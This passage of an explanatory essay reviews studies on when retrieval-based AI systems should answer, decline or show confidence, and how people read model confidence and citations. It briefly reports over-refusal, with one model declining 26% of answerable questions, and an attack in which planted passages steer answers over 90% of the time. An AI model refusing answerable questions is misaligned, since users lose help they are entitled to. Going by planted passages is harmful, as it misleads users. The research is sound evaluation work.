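| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 / 7 / 2 | 5 / 28 / 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 / 2 / 16 | 5 / 29 / 18 |

When the documents lacked enough evidence, every model declined to answer at least half the time. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro did answer, it was right only 5 times out of 26, while GPT-4o was right 12 times out of 20. The models date from 2024 and the numbers are small, so the table is better evidence that the problem exists than of how current models would score.

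Adding documents can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had them. GPT-4o's rate fell much less, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any documents may raise a model's confidence.

### Right without the evidence, wrong with it

The hand-labelled questions were chosen to be hard to answer without good documents. HotpotQA is a standard set of questions that often require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and here Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled whether the documents were sufficient. On the HotpotQA questions with insufficient documents, GPT-4o was right 60% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the warning "the documents do not settle this" would therefore accompany a right answer about one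 time in ten on the hand-labelled questions and about half the time on HotpotQA.

Joren and colleagues examined why models could answer correctly without enough evidence. Some questions allow only "yes" or "no", so a guess has an even chance of being right. Others are ambiguous, and the model guesses the intended meaning. Sometimes the model combines a fact from the documents with one from its training. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to know the role from its training.

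A model can also have all the facts and still combine them wrongly, particularly when a question needs arithmetic or several steps. Or the documents can contain a definite answer that conflicts with the accepted one, as the Anne Archer passage does. Careful reading of the documents will expose the first kind of mistake, but in the second case the documents will support the mistaken answer.

### Combining the label with confidence

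A system that declined to answer whenever the retrieved documents were insufficient would discard many right answers, including about half of GPT-4o's on HotpotQA. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to decline.

The researchers asked Gemini and GPT for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and kept the more likely one. They had Gemma generate 20 answers and judge each five times as correct or incorrect. A smaller model labelled the documents as sufficient or not. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into one probability, then combined this label with the confidence figure. The system answered only when the result exceeded a chosen threshold.

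With invented weights, the formula might be

log-odds of being right = −2 + 4 × confidence + 1 × sufficiency,

where sufficiency is 1 or 0 and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 70% confidence, the combined estimate is 86% with sufficient documents and 69% without. If the threshold is 75%, the system answers only in the first case. At 90% confidence without sufficient documents, the estimate is 83%, so it answers from what the model learned in training.

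Combining the label with confidence raised the share of given answers that were right by 2 to 10 percentage points, compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only its safest questions, and over 5 for Gemini when it answered about 70% of them. The label added nothing for Gemma on Musique, a harder set, where Gemma was right on only 18.4% of the questions and low confidence already flagged most of its errors.

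Training a model to decline was less successful. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples in which they had replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", all in cases where the documents were insufficient. On Musique, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% after, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

A combined threshold helps a system decide whether to answer, but if the system simply declines, the user cannot tell whether to find another document or read the existing ones more carefully. The system already has the sufficiency label and could display it.

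### Where the confidence figure comes from

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Developers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. If a model gives "Tami" a probability of 0.8 and then "Lynn" 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.76. Longer answers get lower figures because each figure is the product of more probabilities, so some methods correct for length. In a related method, P(True), developers ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives the token "True".

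Another approach is to generate several answers and see how many have the same meaning. If eight out of ten name Tami Lynn, the agreement is 80%. This doesn't require access to the token probabilities, but it takes longer.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a figure, such as "80% confident", which users can do with any model. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, cite research in which such figures were less accurate than figures based on token probabilities.

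None of these methods uses any information from outside the model and its documents. Token probabilities rise when the passage names Anne Archer, because "Anne" becomes a likely next token. All ten repeated answers draw on the same passage, so they can all agree on the wrong name, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s two dead-reckoned positions agreed with each other. A confidence figure written by the model could be more informative, because the model could consider a conflict between the passage and what it learned in training. But if its training did not cover the song, the model has no knowledge to compare with the passage.

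Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested the first two approaches with two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. One of their measures is near 0 when ten answers all mean the same thing and near 1 when they all differ. On a set of factual questions, Mistral's score averaged 0.48 without documents, 0.05 with irrelevant documents and 0.03 with the right one, so irrelevant documents made its answers agree almost as closely as the right one did. Llama 2's score fell less, from 0.52 to 0.32, and did not fall at all where the irrelevant documents left the answer unchanged.

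More worryingly, the score also fell when retrieved documents turned Llama 2's right answers into wrong ones, from 0.32 to 0.12 with one search method, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Soudani and colleagues improved the measures by adjusting them based on how well the documents supported the answer. But that adjustment would increase confidence in "Anne Archer" when the false passage is the only one on the subject.

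The confidence figure is also a poor substitute for the sufficiency label. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested models on questions about invented news stories, so they could answer only from the supplied passages. Four methods that examined the generated answer ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones in 50.3% to 52.0% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

### Tests with false and conflicting documents

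Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how well written confidence matched accuracy in four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). With documents from ordinary searches, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 40 percentage points for every model. A model with such a gap might state 90% confidence in answers that are right half the time.

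The researchers then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two other passages. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer made calibration much worse but left average confidence about the same. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence.

Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy by training them on about 2,000 examples. In these, the models first judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed. If the passages conflicted, the models were to base both answer and confidence on what they had learned in earlier training. For Llama 3.1, the average gap fell from 41 to 27 percentage points. This shows that a model's stated confidence can reflect a conflict between passages, though it remained badly calibrated. A false passage is harder to detect when no other passage contradicts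 it.

Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions that came with good documents, documents without the answer, or one passage altered to support a wrong answer among others that did not contain it. Setiawan instructed the models to decline if the documents did not contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 14% and 74% when an altered passage was present, depending on the model and question set. About 63% of the answers given with an altered passage repeated the wrong name from it, and only 3% were right.

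The instruction was about missing information, and the false passage was not missing any. Setiawan counts every answer to such a passage as a failure. This is a strict standard, because the models could answer only 12% of these questions without documents, and a person who had never heard the song would not have caught the false name either.

One way to look for conflict is to compare the model's answer with the one it gives without documents. Setiawan's system declined to answer when the two differed and the model was confident in the answer it gave without documents. With this check, the models answered 13% of the questions that came with false passages, down from 42% with the instruction alone. But they also declined half the questions they had previously answered correctly with good documents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions come with a false passage, and the model would answer 500 of the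 others correctly. At these rates, the check would prevent about 14 answers based on false passages and discard about 250 correct ones. It would be better to show the user both answers and mark the conflict than to decline.

Larger models may do better when documents openly contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and declined to answer each time, while many other models relied on one source. But Claude also declined to answer 26% of the questions for which it had enough information, the highest rate of any model tested.

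Attackers can plant false documents. Setiawan cites an attack in which five planted passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer over 90% of the time. As with false satellite signals, the attacker supplies the evidence that the system uses to estimate its confidence.

### How people read a model's confidence

A user who never sees a confidence figure has to judge the answer from its wording. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answered questions without retrieved documents and explained their answers. The 301 participants read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence.

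Participants were generally too confident in answers to multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.59 to 0.60 for participants and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token-based confidence; guessing would give 0.5. On the usual signal detection assumptions, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.3 for participants and 1.0 for the models.

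Even the models' confidence figures leave many errors mixed with right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.70 to 0.85 across several methods for realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. Confidence figures can be well calibrated on average without distinguishing mistakes from right answers well.

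In a second set of experiments, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People gave lower estimates that an answer was correct when the explanation sounded unsure, and higher ones when it sounded sure. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at judging whether the answers were right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

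However, participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. Most knew little about the subjects, and in 82% of multiple-choice responses they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell from the model's stated doubt when to be careful, but it gave them no evidence to check, which retrieved documents could have provided.

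### Showing people sources

Most products that answer from retrieved documents cite them, so users can check the sources, but the citations don't indicate whether the documents are any good. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people submitted questions to a website and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised their trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions. People who opened the citations reported lower trust, but they may have opened them because they already had doubts.

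Citations are more useful when people read them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions after seeing a model's answer, with or without an explanation and sources. The table shows how often participants were right when the model was wrong.

| What accompanied the model's answer | Participants who answered correctly |
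|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

People also spent longer on the task when they had sources, especially when the model was wrong. In terms of the checking rule, reading the sources took time but caught more errors. Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit, perhaps because a fluent account made reading the source seem unnecessary. Even with sources alone, people failed to give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. These sources were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment does not show how people would handle the Anne Archer passage.

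*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) comes closer to testing both kinds of statement. In an online survey, people compared six ways of showing how likely a response was to be factual and two ways of linking it to sources. They preferred the display that coloured every phrase by its score, and trusted the model more with it than with plain text. Source links also raised trust but did not make accuracy easier to judge. The survey compared designs within each kind, so it cannot show whether scores or links led to better decisions.

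Users seem to want both warnings and statements of confidence. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 20% of participants suggested consistent citations, 16% asked for clear warnings about uncertainty, and several wanted a confidence score. But none of these studies compared the warning "the documents do not answer this question", the closest equivalent to a warning about a doubtful input, with a confidence figure for the same answers.

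### Reading, searching again or checking the reasoning

The two statements still direct a user to different work, as the table shows.

| Documents | Confidence in the answer | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Low | Read the source and check each step from it to the answer |
| Sufficient | High | Seek an independent source if a mistake would be serious |
| Insufficient | High | Find a source, since the answer may rest on old training data |
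| Insufficient | Low | Set the answer aside and search elsewhere |
| Contradictory | Either | Compare the documents' dates and origins, then look for another |

A second source is independent if it did not copy the first. Three web pages that repeat the same false name are no better evidence than one, but the model's confidence may rise with each.

A single label for a whole answer can also be too coarse. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the documents cover only in part, where a model should answer some parts and decline others. If someone asks who sang a song and when it was recorded, and the documents give only the singer, a warning about the whole answer would cast doubt on a name that the user could confirm in seconds. If the model instead said "The documents do not give a recording date", the user would know to look only for the date.
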